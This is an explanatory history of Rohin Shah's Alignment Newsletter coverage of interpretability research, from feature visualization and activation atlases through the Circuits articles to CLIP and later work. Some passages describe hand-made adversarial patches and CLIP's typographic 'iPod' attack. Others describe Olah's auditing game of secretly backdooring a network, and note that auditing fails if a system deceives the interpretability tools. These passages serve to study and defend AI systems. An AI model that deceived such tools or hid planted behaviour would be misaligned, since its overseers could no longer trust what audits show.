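# Rohin Shah's Alignment Newsletter on interpretability and the Circuits research, 2018–2021

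## The newsletter and its coverage of feature visualization

The Alignment Newsletter was a weekly email digest of research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want of them. Rohin Shah started it in April 2018, while he was a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley. It regularly covered interpretability, also called transparency, which is research that tries to explain what a trained neural network computes. Much of that coverage was about work by Chris Olah and his colleagues at Google and OpenAI. They began by making pictures of what individual neurons respond to, and in their Circuits articles, from 2020, they used such pictures to work out the algorithms inside an image classifier.

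Shah's *Alignment Newsletter* (2018), an index on the forum LessWrong, lists 173 issues. According to the audio edition, Shah's *Alignment Newsletter Podcast*, the last two came out in July 2022 after a long break, which he attributed to being busy and a bit tired of writing the newsletter.

Shah sent the first issue to himself and one test recipient. A year later the newsletter had 889 subscribers, according to his *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective* (2019). Perhaps 100 to 200 of them could be researchers in AI technical safety, strategy and policy. To find out about the rest, he drew 25 names at random. Six were researchers with no publicly obvious interest in existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe), four belonged to the community concerned with it, and he could not trace five. He still wrote for specialists and assumed readers knew their jargon.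 Because nearly everyone in the field read the newsletter, he considered whether they might all come to believe something just because he had printed it, but this did not worry him much. The list grew to 2,443 by the time of *Alignment Newsletter Three Year Retrospective* (2021), and to more than 2,600 by that December, according to the EA Forum's short reference entry *Alignment Newsletter*.

Shah wrote about Olah's work as a well-read outsider to interpretability. He began his doctorate in program synthesis, the automatic writing of computer programs, and in his fourth year joined the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley. As CHAI's *Rohin Shah* describes it, he worked there on systems that learn to assist a user whose wishes they do not know at the start.

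### Summaries, opinions and bylines

A typical entry summarized a paper or post, followed by an opinion credited to whoever wrote the summary. Shah thought the opinions were probably the newsletter's key feature. In *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective*, he argued that the literature leans positive because people who write papers think their ideas are important, and that a researcher who did not do the work can help readers judge how much it matters. The 66 readers who answered a 2021 survey rated the regular summaries slightly higher than the opinions, with averages of 4.27 and 3.95 out of 5.

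Shortly afterwards, in issue 149, Shah explained how he separated summaries from opinions. A summary contained claims the authors would agree with, and an opinion contained claims he believed, whether or not the authors did. He usually left claims he thought were wrong out of a summary. If such a claim was central to the article, he included it and often disagreed with it in the opinion underneath. A claim's appearance in a summary is therefore weak evidence that Shah believed it. He was describing his practice in 2021, which he said had drifted since the early issues.

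By 2021 Shah was choosing articles partly for how well they fitted his understanding of alignment. In *Alignment Newsletter Three Year Retrospective*, he warned readers not to treat the newsletter as an evaluation of anyone's work. When a paper had left him lukewarm, talking to its authors almost always raised his opinion of it.

Richard Ngo and Dan Hendrycks joined Shah as co-writers in the first year, and six more people followed after a call for contributors. In the early issues only the co-writers' entries carried a byline; by 2020 every entry had one. The bylines matter for interpretability because two of the entries most easily mistaken for Shah's are by other people. Nicholas wrote the entry on the Circuits articles in issue 111, of August 2020, and declared himself "largely convinced" by them. Robert wrote the entry in issue 116 on a method for explaining neurons. Both signed with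 only a first name. Shah edited and published these entries, which shows that he found the work worth his readers' time, but the opinions in them are not his.

Shah left Berkeley for DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, during the same years. Issue 111 has no notice about his employer, but issue 142, of March 2021, opens with a notice that he works at DeepMind and that the newsletter represents his personal views. He most likely moved in the seven months between the two issues, although he may have added the notice some time after moving. He was still at Berkeley when he covered the earlier work on feature visualization in issue 49, in 2019, and was at DeepMind by the time his long review of the Circuits articles appeared in issue 142.

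### How feature visualization works

An image classifier is a neural network that takes the pixels of a picture and returns a score for each of a fixed set of labels. It computes these scores using several layers of neurons. Each neuron takes in numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes on a single number, its activation. The weights are fixed after training, while the activations vary from picture to picture. A feature is something the network detects in its input, such as a curve or a dog's head. The network represents a feature by the activation of one neuron or of several in combination.

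The neurons in the middle layers have no labels, and their activations are just numbers without units. Feature visualization gives these numbers meaning by reversing the usual process of feeding in a picture and reading off the activations. The researcher picks a neuron and searches for the picture that activates it most.

The search starts from an image of random noise. The researcher runs the image through the network and computes the gradient of the chosen neuron's activation with respect to the image, which shows how much the activation would rise if each pixel's value rose slightly. Training uses gradients to change the network's weights, but this procedure keeps the weights fixed and changes the image. The researcher moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the activation, then repeats the cycle, typically hundreds of times, until a recognisable pattern appears.

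Left unchecked, this procedure tends to produce a kind of patterned static, which excites the neuron strongly and means nothing to a person. A penalty for unnatural images holds it back. If *a*ⱼ(*x*) is the activation of neuron *j* on image *x*, *R*(*x*) measures how unnatural the image is (for instance, how sharply neighbouring pixels differ), and λ sets how much that counts, the search is for

x̂ = argmaxₓ [ aⱼ(x) − λR(x) ]

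and each step, with η for the step size, is

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + η ∇ₓ [ aⱼ(xₜ) − λR(xₜ) ]

Another safeguard, transformation robustness, involves slightly shifting, rotating or rescaling the image before each optimization step, so that only patterns that survive these changes keep getting stronger. Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert described these methods in their 2017 article *Feature Visualization*.

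### *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan, Johnson and colleagues, 2018), the article that first put feature visualizations to wider use, appeared on 6 March 2018, a month before the newsletter's first issue. Olah and colleagues complained that researchers usually study interpretability techniques in isolation, and set out to combine them. Shah covered the article a year later, in issue 49, as background to its sequel, and gave no separate opinion of it there.

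He thought the key idea of the earlier work was naming neurons. Once a neuron has a picture, it can be called the "tennis ball neuron" or the "fuzzy texture neuron", and a person can follow what the network does with it. In issue 142 he was still amazed at how much this helped. Names alone do not show how neurons work together, so Olah and his co-authors turned to attribution, a way of dividing up responsibility for the network's output. Earlier methods usually attributed a classification to the input's pixels, while *Building Blocks* attributed it to the named neurons.

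A neuron's attribution to a label is its activation multiplied by the rate at which the label's score rises with that activation. If a neuron has an activation of 3, and each extra unit would add 0.2 to the score for "tennis ball", its attribution to that label is 0.6. This treats the rest of the network as linear, an approximation that is exact only for the last layer before the scores. The result also applies to only one picture at a time, and Shah saw the sequel as an attempt to show how a network uses its neurons in general.

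### Activation atlases

The sequel was *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), by Carter, Armstrong, Schubert, Olah and colleagues. It studied InceptionV1, the classifier that won the 2014 contest on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. InceptionV1 applies the same neurons to hundreds of overlapping patches of each picture, so every layer produces hundreds of lists of activations, called activation vectors, per picture.

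To build an atlas of one layer, Carter and colleagues fed a million ImageNet pictures through the network and kept one activation vector from each, from a random patch away from the edges. A dimensionality-reduction algorithm then placed these vectors, which might have 512 entries each, on a flat map with similar ones close together. The researchers divided the map into a grid, averaged the vectors in each cell, and ran feature visualization on the average. They also averaged the attributions to show which label each cell most supports.

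Visualizing an average vector takes a small change to the search, because the target is now a combination of neurons. If *v* is the target vector and *h* the vector that the evolving image produces, the obvious quantity to maximise is their dot product, *h*·*v*. Carter and colleagues multiplied this by a power of the cosine of the angle between the two, which gives

(h·v)ⁿ⁺¹ / (‖h‖ ‖v‖)ⁿ

Suppose *v* has length 1. An image vector of length 10 that points exactly along *v* has a dot product of 10 with it, and so does one of length 20 that points 60 degrees away. With *n* = 2, the first still scores 10, but the second scores only 2.5. The search therefore favours images that activate the requested combination and little else.

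In an atlas of a middle layer, animal heads shade into fur, then into legs on various kinds of ground, then into beaches and open water. Other regions show lettering, people, and fruit sorted mostly by colour. Sand and water occupy separate cells in that layer, but by the last layer they have merged into a single sandbar. Atlases restricted to particular labels show how the classifier separates similar things. In a middle layer, windows, crane-like structures and water all support "fireboat". On their own, windows support "streetcar" even more strongly. The background helps distinguish the two, since water supports "fireboat" and buildings support "streetcar".

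Some of these comparisons exposed mistakes. In the comparison of "grey whale" with "great white shark", one cell on the shark's side looked like a baseball. The same detector apparently responded both to the red stitching on a ball and to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. When the researchers pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, the top label changed to "great white shark". A larger baseball changed it to "baseball". Pasting in noodles could make the network label a frying pan as a wok, and pasting in something resembling part of a steam locomotive could make it label a snorkeller as a scuba diver, because it was using its locomotive detectors for air tanks.

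Pictures like these are adversarial examples, inputs designed to make a network fail. The researchers tried ten sample patches on 1,000 training images of the relevant class. The patches changed the label to the intended one in about two out of five cases, and in about half when the researchers could choose the best corner and size. They also compared each patch with a patch of random noise, to check that it did more than cover part of the picture. In OpenAI's announcement, Olah and Schubert put the success rate of the noodles at 45% and that of some other patches at up to 93%. Carter and colleagues, who tested only one network, acknowledged that computer-optimised patches are much more reliable.

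Shah called the attacks "quite effective", which is fair for attacks made by hand. He was excited that people could make them at all. The researchers had used the atlas to form a belief about how the network worked, and from that belief they predicted a failure that nobody had known to look for. Shah called this a clear demonstration "that we are learning something real about the network". The evidence supports him, within limits. A misleading picture of the network would be unlikely to have led to the baseball, but the successes came from comparisons that the researchers had selected, and many other comparisons yield no such patch.

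In issue 116, Robert reviewed a method by Jesse Mu and colleagues that describes a neuron with a logical formula, such as "water or river, and not blue". They used the same test, pasting objects into pictures to change the classifier's label. Some of their examples also fooled classifiers with a different architecture, which suggests that the flaw lay in the training data. Like Shah before him, Robert took the attacks as a sign that the method was doing something meaningful.

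Shah disagreed with Carter and colleagues about why activation atlases work. They presented atlases as a way to see neurons in combination, and compared single neurons to letters and common combinations to words. Shah thought the key insight was the choice of data. Most possible inputs are nothing like the pictures a network was built for, and he saw little to gain from understanding what the network does with them. A technique that aims to explain the network's behaviour on every possible input must cover those as well, and will produce material that no one can interpret. An atlas contains only activations that real photographs produced, so a person can expect it to make sense.

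The atlas's makers also listed this dependence on sampled data as a limitation, since the atlas shows nothing that the sample does not contain. The restriction can be both a strength and a limitation, and which matters more depends on the use. It removes clutter for someone who wants to know how a classifier handles ordinary photographs, but it also removes part of what someone worried about rare and unfamiliar situations needs to see. The baseball example weakens this contrast a little, because an atlas of ordinary photographs still led people to predict how the classifier would respond to a whale with a baseball in the corner, which is not an ordinary photograph.

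Olah and Schubert wrote for OpenAI that engineers can review the code of a critical program before they deploy it, but have had far less ability to do the same with a neural network. The atlases made Olah and Schubert more optimistic that interpretability "in a strong sense" was possible for vision models. Shah's opinion was that the next step would be to use interpretability to fix a network. He noted that this would also require ways for people to adjust a network by hand, which fell outside the field as researchers usually defined it. Carter and colleagues called atlases inadequate for helping researchers improve their models, in part because the atlases of two slightly different networks cannot usefully be compared.

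## The Circuits research as the newsletter reported it

An activation atlas shows what a layer responds to, but not how the network computes that layer from the one before. The Circuits articles studied that computation in the same classifier, InceptionV1. Distill, an online machine-learning journal, published them from March 2020 as a "thread" of short articles open to outside comment, and described them as early-stage exploratory research. InceptionV1 has around 10,000 distinct neurons, which seemed few enough for a group of people to examine one by one.

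### Three claims about neural networks

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, opened the thread with three claims:

1. Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks. They correspond to directions, and people can rigorously study and understand them.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, which people can also rigorously study and understand.
3. Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. This is the universality claim.

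A direction is a weighted combination of the neurons in one layer, and a single neuron is the simplest case. Olah and colleagues called the claims speculative but saw value in stating a strong version of an idea that might turn out to be false. They compared the claims with three that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims survive in modern biology, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong.

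The newsletter gave a milder version of the claims in *Zoom In*, one that was easier to accept. In issue 111 of the *Alignment Newsletter*, Nicholas wrote that features and the weights connecting them are understandable, and that different models learn analogous features. Shah reused this wording in issue 142. It leaves out the claims that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks and that they correspond to directions. It also limits universality to features, while *Zoom In* had included circuits.

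### The evidence from curve detectors

Olah and colleagues listed seven kinds of evidence that a neuron really detects what it appears to detect. Their main example was a family of ten neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1 that respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, each at a different orientation. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) devoted a separate article, *Curve Detectors*, to these ten neurons. Shah thought it was probably the best article in the thread, and told readers to look at it because so much of the argument was in the pictures.

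Feature visualization, which searches for the image that most activates a neuron, produced curves every time, even when the researchers rewarded varied results. The search adds to an image only what raises the activation, so this is evidence that curves themselves cause the neuron to fire, rather than something that tends to accompany curves. However, this evidence comes only from extreme, artificial images.

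For ordinary images the researchers used dataset examples, which gave the least tidy of the seven results. Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing how strongly they had activated the neuron. His groups were curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images, and curves turned more than 45 degrees from the preferred orientation. Strong activations matched his curve labels well, but weak activations, which are the majority, matched less well. When the researchers weighted each activation by its size and frequency, curves and imperfect curves made up only 55% of the total. They put the rest down to labelling errors and noise. They had some evidence for this, because attribution revealed faint curves in pictures where Cammarata had seen none. After hundreds of images he had begun to see afterimages of curves and could no longer trust his eyes.

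For more control, the researchers drew synthetic curves of many orientations and curvatures. The best of these activated a detector up to 24 standard deviations above its average on the dataset. Changing the colour or filling in the shape made little difference, but tiny changes of orientation or curvature could move the activation by several standard deviations, so Cammarata and colleagues called the detectors fragile. In a test they called joint tuning, they rotated photographs that activated one detector. As that detector's activation fell, its neighbour's rose, and together the ten detectors covered nearly the full circle of orientations.

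The remaining evidence comes from the weights. Written out, the activation of neuron *j* is

aⱼ = max(0, Σᵢ wᵢⱼaᵢ + bⱼ)

where *a*ᵢ is the activation of neuron *i* in the layer before, *w*ᵢⱼ is the weight between the two and *b*ⱼ is a constant. In InceptionV1 each of these weights is really a small grid of numbers, because the neuron takes input from several neighbouring positions in the picture. For the curve detectors the grid is 5 by 5. Between an early, cruder curve detector and a later one of the same orientation, the positive weights lie along the shape of the curve. The later neuron is therefore adding up evidence for short curved pieces at each point where its preferred curve would pass. Early detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights there and count against it.

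Evidence for a feature comes from how it is used as well as how it is implemented. Later neurons with strong input from the curve detectors respond to circles, spirals and curved surfaces, as one would hope. Finally, the researchers set the weights of a new network by hand, following their account of the algorithm, and got working curve detectors.

Shah pointed out that these last three kinds of evidence support the claim about circuits as well as the claim about features. Olah and colleagues conceded that they did not know what many of the smaller weights were for, and that a neuron might still respond to something else on rare occasions. Curves are also a favourable case, since anyone might guess that an image classifier would detect them. The thread's high-low frequency detectors are a better test because nobody had predicted them. They respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas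 on the other, which helps to find the edge of an object in front of a blurred background. Shah valued the article about them mainly because the researchers had used their tools to discover something new.

### Dog heads, cars and polysemantic neurons

ImageNet has around a hundred breeds of dog among its labels, so InceptionV1 devotes many neurons to dogs. *Zoom In* traced one circuit for dog heads across four layers. In three of those layers, the network has two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right, and each inhibits the other. Later neurons take positive input from both and respond to a dog's head whichever way it faces. Olah and colleagues were surprised that training had produced this. Position matters in the circuit, whereas a cruder one could have reached a similar result by responding to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout. For example, a neuron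 for a head with a neck takes positive input from head detectors only on the correct side. The evidence was thinner here than for curves. Olah and colleagues had not yet tested their theory by editing the circuit's weights, which they left for a later article, and they noted that some connections bypass the two pathways.

Other neurons are hard to explain this way. One neuron in a later layer responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Feature visualization shows whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets rather than a quality that cats and cars share. Olah and colleagues called such neurons polysemantic and regarded them as a major challenge. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the weight between them represents 25 possible relationships, so nobody can read it as one step of an algorithm.

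The Circuits researchers thought that polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated features, arise from superposition, in which a network spreads a feature over neurons that mainly detect something else. For example, InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars quite cleanly, from windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. In the next layer, the network spreads this car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs.

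A toy example shows why this could be useful. Suppose three neurons each respond to a different breed of dog, and a car activates all three equally. A later neuron that adds up the three activations and subtracts 2 outputs 1 for a car and 0 for any single dog, because negative totals become zero. Another neuron that takes the first activation and subtracts the other two detects the first breed and ignores the car. The three neurons now represent four features. The scheme fails if a car and a dog appear in the same picture, so it is useful only when they rarely do.

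Nicholas listed polysemantic neurons among the phenomena that researchers did not yet fully understand. Shah's longer review does not mention them, which is its most serious omission because *Zoom In* emphasized the problem so heavily.

### Nicholas's review and Shah's

After three articles, Nicholas was "largely convinced" that people could understand most of what neural networks do in this way. His evidence came mostly from the early layers of one network, InceptionV1, where features are simplest. The researchers had sorted all 1,056 neurons in the first five layers, about a tenth of the network's total, into groups. In the first layer, 85% of the neurons detect plain edges or contrasts of colour. For deeper layers, he had only selected examples, such as the dog heads.

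His main open question was whether the approach would scale, and whether networks become more or less interpretable as they grow more powerful. He wanted a numerical measure of interpretability that someone could track each year for the best vision models. He also asked how features develop during training, and what happens to them when a model overfits, fitting its training examples too closely to do well on new ones.

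The Circuits thread had several more articles by the time Shah returned to it in issue 142 of the *Alignment Newsletter*. He called the progress "pretty incredible". He compared naming a neuron by its visualization to giving a variable in a program an informative name. Once the neurons on both sides have names, a grid of weights between them starts to read like a line of code. The researchers' thoroughness also impressed him. Three independent pieces of evidence were usually enough to convince him, and the researchers would then produce three more. He thought the field needed this sort of care because it had been so hard to make reasonable claims about what networks do.

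The handwritten curve detectors impressed Shah most. The circuit has around 50,000 parameters, and according to Shah, one of the researchers set the values without looking at the original network. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) credits Olah with the artificial network and Cammarata with expanding it. In this network, simple edge filters feed rough line detectors, which feed detectors for lines and early curves, which feed the final curve detectors. On drawn curves of various radii and orientations, the artificial neurons behaved approximately like those in the original network.

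Shah took this as strong evidence that at least one person really understood the curve detectors, and it is hard to see how someone with a mistaken account of the algorithm could have done it. He also noted that the handwritten version, unlike the original, was not robust to colours and textures. This gap is larger than his brief aside suggests, because Cammarata and colleagues had treated tolerance of colour and texture as part of what it means to detect curves, and had described finding curves across natural images as arguably unsolved in classical computer vision. The reimplementation confirmed their account of the geometry but did not reproduce the robustness that lets the original detectors work on photographs.

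#### Equivariance

A person can hold 50,000 parameters in mind only because most of them repeat. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, described how networks learn many transformed copies of one feature. Formally, a function *f* is equivariant to a transformation *g* if

f(g·x) = g·f(x)

Rotating the picture by a tenth of a turn shifts the list of the ten curve detectors' activations by one place. The grid of weights that builds each detector is also roughly a rotated copy of the grid that builds the next, so understanding one detector is enough to understand all ten. Many of the neurons that feed the curve detectors come in rotated families as well. Shah estimated that these symmetries reduce the number of parameters to explain about 50-fold, to roughly 1,000.

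Members of other families differ in hue or size, or are mirror images, like the dog heads. Olah and colleagues compared discovering a family to noticing that a program contains the same function many times. They tested the idea by training a network in which they forced half the neurons to come in 16 rotated copies. Its accuracy was very poor, but it learned recognisable counterparts of InceptionV1's curve, boundary and fur detectors, as they had predicted. They also warned that someone must first do a lot of work to find the families, and that one member may be wired slightly differently, in which case treating the copies as identical would hide the exception.

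#### Shah's reservations

Shah was enthusiastic, but he noted that the curve circuit's 50,000 parameters are far fewer than the billions in large language models. Even one billion is 20,000 times as many. Equivariance might narrow the gap, but he did not know whether it was common in networks trained on realistic tasks or specific to vision, and he was curious what it would look like in language. If it is specific to vision, the 50-fold reduction that made the curve circuit manageable would not carry over to language models.

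He called universality the most speculative of the three claims and wrote that it had no direct support, though many vision networks seemed to learn the same early features. Olah and colleagues agreed. They had seen curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in several architectures, and in networks trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet, but they called this evidence anecdotal. Earlier studies had found highly correlated neurons in different networks. This is weak evidence that the neurons detect the same feature, because a detector of fur texture and a detector of dogs' bodies would also correlate. Olah and colleagues did not think their research would collapse if universality proved false. But it would have to focus on a few important models, and researchers could not hope for one catalogue of features that applied to all models.

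### The apple with "iPod" written on it

Issue 142 also covered *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021), which applied these methods to a newer model, OpenAI's CLIP. CLIP encodes pictures and captions as vectors, and is trained to make a picture's vector similar to that of its caption. The paper reports neurons in CLIP that respond to the same idea in several forms. One responds to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him, and the written word "spider".

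Because CLIP is sensitive to writing, text in an image can make it misclassify an object. It correctly classifies a Granny Smith apple, but if someone tapes a piece of paper with "iPod" written on it to the apple, CLIP's top label becomes "iPod", with near certainty. OpenAI called this a typographic attack.

Shah disliked that description, and his reason lay in how CLIP classifies. The user supplies a caption for each permitted label, such as "an image of an iPod", and the program picks the label whose caption is most similar to the picture:

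label = argmax꜀ similarity(picture, "an image of *c*")

None of the permitted captions describes an apple with a piece of paper on it. The output shows which of those captions scored highest, but not what else the model has encoded about the picture. CLIP might well "know", as Shah put it, that the picture contained both an apple and a note. The evidence was too weak to support the claim that CLIP thinks it is looking at an iPod.

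Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, answered in the comments that this had already been settled, and linked to experiments with better captions. He added that short class names are a poor test, since "crane" in ImageNet, for example, could mean a bird or a machine. Shah reported the experiments, which he credited to Noa Nabeshima, in issue 143 of the *Alignment Newsletter*. Better captions greatly reduced the errors, and Shah concluded that CLIP does "know" it is looking at an apple with paper on it. That supports his caution about describing the model's mistake, but the attack still produces the wrong label for anyone who uses the simple captions.

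In *Pixels still beat text* (2021), Stanislav Fort pasted handwritten stickers with the correct label onto the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures. CLIP's accuracy rose from 87.37% to 100%. Pixel changes too small for a person to notice could still change the label CLIP chose, and Shah suggested that explaining why might be a good challenge for Circuits researchers.

CLIP also showed a limit to studying neurons one at a time. It could often recognise that a photograph came from San Francisco, and sometimes even the neighbourhood, but the researchers could not find a San Francisco neuron or any obvious combination of "California" and "city". OpenAI suspected that the model encoded this information as a direction or a more complicated shape.

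### The three claims in 2025 and 2026

Research since then has moved away from the single neuron. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, conclude that networks do not naturally divide into neurons or layers, largely because so many neurons are polysemantic. The most common alternative is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a layer's activation vector *h* as a sum of a few directions from a long list. It learns a matrix *D*, whose columns are the directions, and a vector *z* of their strengths, by minimising

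‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where the first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction and the second pushes most of the strengths to zero. As *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) recounts, researchers used this method to split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, and later extracted roughly 34 million from Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model. It works on the original subject too. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports further curve detectors, in gaps that the known ones had left, and shows that some polysemantic neurons separate into simpler features.

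These results favour the original wording of the first claim, which refers to directions, over the newsletter's shorter version, but they do not settle whether directions are fundamental. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) consider the idea that features are directions a useful approximation with known exceptions, including some features that are curved surfaces. They still call superposition a hypothesis, because polysemantic neurons can appear even in a network with enough neurons to give each feature its own.

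Researchers have extended the second claim from vision to language models, where they have found circuits of attention heads, the parts that move information between words. One pair of heads helps a model pick up patterns from earlier in its input. According to Barez and colleagues, most current methods explain how a model produced one particular token, roughly a word, and do not easily explain behaviour that unfolds over many. The explanations are often incomplete, and producing them takes more resources as models grow. Finding a mechanism also does not guarantee control over the behaviour. On Nicholas's question about scale, researchers can now extract millions of features from large models, but understanding how those features interact has proved much harder.

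Universality remains the least certain claim, partly because people mean different things by it. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that networks might share features, circuits or only an abstract algorithm, and that researchers rarely say which. Barez and colleagues find reasonable support for the weaker idea that networks converge on similar algorithms and recurring patterns. The stronger idea, that their internal representations converge, has less support, and that support depends on fragile measures of similarity. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) describes mixed evidence from language models. Some studies found similar circuits in several models, but another found that models trained from different random starting points may implement different ones. If circuits are universal, researchers could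 reuse an analysis of one model on the next and save much of the work, as Olah and colleagues described in 2020. For this reason, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) still lists universal circuits as a direction for future research.

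## Why Shah thought understanding networks would help

Shah wanted interpretability research to succeed before the Circuits articles gave him much evidence that it could. Most of his reasons date from 2019, and he gave them in forum comments and an interview more than in the newsletter. They are general arguments about engineering and how AI will develop. In his survey of the field, *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* (2020), Shah wrote that he barely touched on interpretability because he had not been following it closely.

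### Olah's case for interpretability

Several of the comments respond to *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), a post by the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger. It described how Olah expected interpretability to help with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly anything a person can. Hubinger warned that the post was his own interpretation, but Olah replied that it was pretty accurate.

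Olah's main hope was auditing. Before releasing a system, its developers would check what it had learned, and if they found something dangerous, they would discard the system and train another. His team at OpenAI practised with a game in which one researcher secretly altered a network, for instance so that it labelled any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another then had to find the change using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's mistakes. Hubinger added that auditing could help a lot as long as the system is not trying to deceive the tools.

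Olah also hoped that researchers would come to design networks deliberately instead of by trial and error. Even partial understanding would then make it more obvious what they still didn't understand. People who have only seen bridges made by piling up wood may see nothing wrong with a bigger pile, but once they have seen an engineer analyse a bridge, they notice when nobody has analysed one.

His other two ideas were more speculative. One was to give a network feedback on how it reached an answer, although this might train it to look good in the interface without reasoning any better. The other was to build "microscope AI", a model that makes predictions but never acts. People would look inside it to see what it had learned about the world, then decide for themselves what to do. Olah doubted that microscopes could compete with systems that act on their own, so he put most of his hope in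 the other uses.

The Alignment Newsletter covered the post in issue 72, where a co-writer, Matthew, wrote both the summary and the opinion. Matthew called transparency tools his best guess for how to avoid deception and catastrophic planning by AI systems, and he was most excited about auditing and feedback. Shah gave his own views in the comments under the post.

### Understanding as ordinary engineering

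Olah accepted that research explaining how networks work may also help people build more powerful ones sooner. He thought the outcome depended on whether deliberate design could beat automated methods such as neural architecture search, in which a program tries many network designs. If it could, AI would advance faster, but researchers would also switch to a way of working that makes alignment easier. If it could not, neither would happen, and auditing would still be useful.

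In the comments under Hubinger's post, a forum member called Raemon said he found this argument interesting but was wary of it because it seemed a little too clever. Shah replied that it seemed clever only to someone who sorts research into capabilities and alignment. He suggested starting from the plainer view that people make useful things that do what they want by understanding the parts and combining them deliberately. If they combine parts at random, the result either fails or has unintended effects. Shah thought this was true of almost every scientific and technical field. Random combination might appear to work well in AI, he thought, because outsiders do not see all the attempts that fail. On this view, a better understanding of AI is good even if it brings AGI closer.

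Raemon said he already accepted most of that, but he worried that "some understanding here may be more dangerous than no understanding". He gave a moderate probability to people learning enough to build a powerful system but not enough to make it safe.

Shah replied that, as a rule of thumb, he discounts an action's indirect effects, and more steeply the more steps they take. He thought the direct effect of understanding AI better is that people are more likely to build useful systems that do what they want. Raemon's worry was about an indirect effect, and it depended on assuming both that there is a range of understanding in which people can build capable systems but not safe ones, and that the field is still below it. Shah also thought the worry led to strange conclusions. If the field had to pass through that range, it would build the dangerous systems first and everyone would die. The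 best plan would then be to race ahead and hope to leap over the range, or to work in secret until someone knew how to build a capable and safe system.

The rule is a reasonable guard against clever arguments, but it only sets a starting estimate, which evidence about a particular case can change. The strange conclusions also follow only if the dangerous range is certain to be fatal. Raemon had said it might be dangerous, and someone who thinks so could want the field to cross it slowly and carefully.

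Olah's reply to Raemon was more direct. He wrote that existing methods were so far ahead of principled design that interpretability would have to improve a great deal before it sped up capabilities, and that it would bring significant benefits before then. He would be more cautious if he saw it already speeding up capabilities. Raemon can check for that, whereas Shah's rule doesn't include a warning sign to look for.

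Shah made one large concession. He did not expect his engineering view to be very accurate if AI progress was discontinuous.

### Noticing problems and solving them

In a gradual takeoff, AI capabilities rise steadily, and systems fail in survivable ways before any can fail catastrophically. In a discontinuous takeoff, capabilities jump to a dangerous level. The two need not differ in how long they take. In *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019), an interview with AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, Shah described gradual progress as a system twice as capable as a human, then one three times as capable, then four. He would worry if people had a system twice as capable for a few months and then someone deployed one that was 10,000 times as capable.

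Shah applied this distinction to interpretability in an exchange with Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI safety, in the autumn of 2019. Dai supported interpretability research, but mainly because he was not optimistic about any approach and thought people should try many. He found the usual reasons for optimism very questionable. One was Olah's idea that researchers could translate a network into code that people can read, then use that code to give feedback on the network's reasoning. In a comment on Hubinger's post, Dai called this "programming by nudging" and said it seemed a very inefficient way to write a program.

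Shah agreed that transparency tools were unlikely to be enough for anyone who expected a discontinuous takeoff or wanted a proof that an AGI was safe. If takeoff was gradual, he thought ordinary engineering practices were the right sort of response, and interpretability tools were probably the most obvious ones to try. He expected such practices to work well because they usually do. But they make things highly, not perfectly, reliable, so his argument also requires that the first failure be survivable. His case for interpretability was more modest than Olah's, and he suspected that Olah, Hubinger and others would not defend it on these grounds.

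Dai objected that people can know about a problem and still not fix it. Many think the AI in social media pushes public discussion in bad directions, yet companies keep using it because they have no technical solution and face competition. More capable systems might push civilization off course in the same way. Shah answered that this was largely a problem of social coordination. Engineering practices let people notice that something is wrong before it becomes catastrophic, and if they cannot fix it, they have to agree to stop using the system. He doubted there was wide agreement that recommendation algorithms do more harm than good. He also said he would not expect transparency to help if every AI sincerely helped its users but competition drove those users to sacrifice everything except productivity.

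By the end they had narrowed the disagreement. Dai accepted that there was more reason to be optimistic about noticing trouble, and said his complaint was about people who expected interpretability to solve alignment. He thought this mattered for policy because strategists need accurate beliefs about how hard alignment is.

Shah's case therefore depends on what people do once they have noticed a problem. He told AI Impacts that researchers would probably fix the underlying problems instead of patching the symptoms. His example was algorithmic fairness, which attracted a great deal of research after someone noticed that AI systems were unfair. He added that companies had kept using the systems in the meantime, which he thought was right because the benefits outweighed the harm. The example shows that a visible problem attracts research, but not that people would withdraw a profitable system,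 which Shah's answer to Dai requires when no fix exists.

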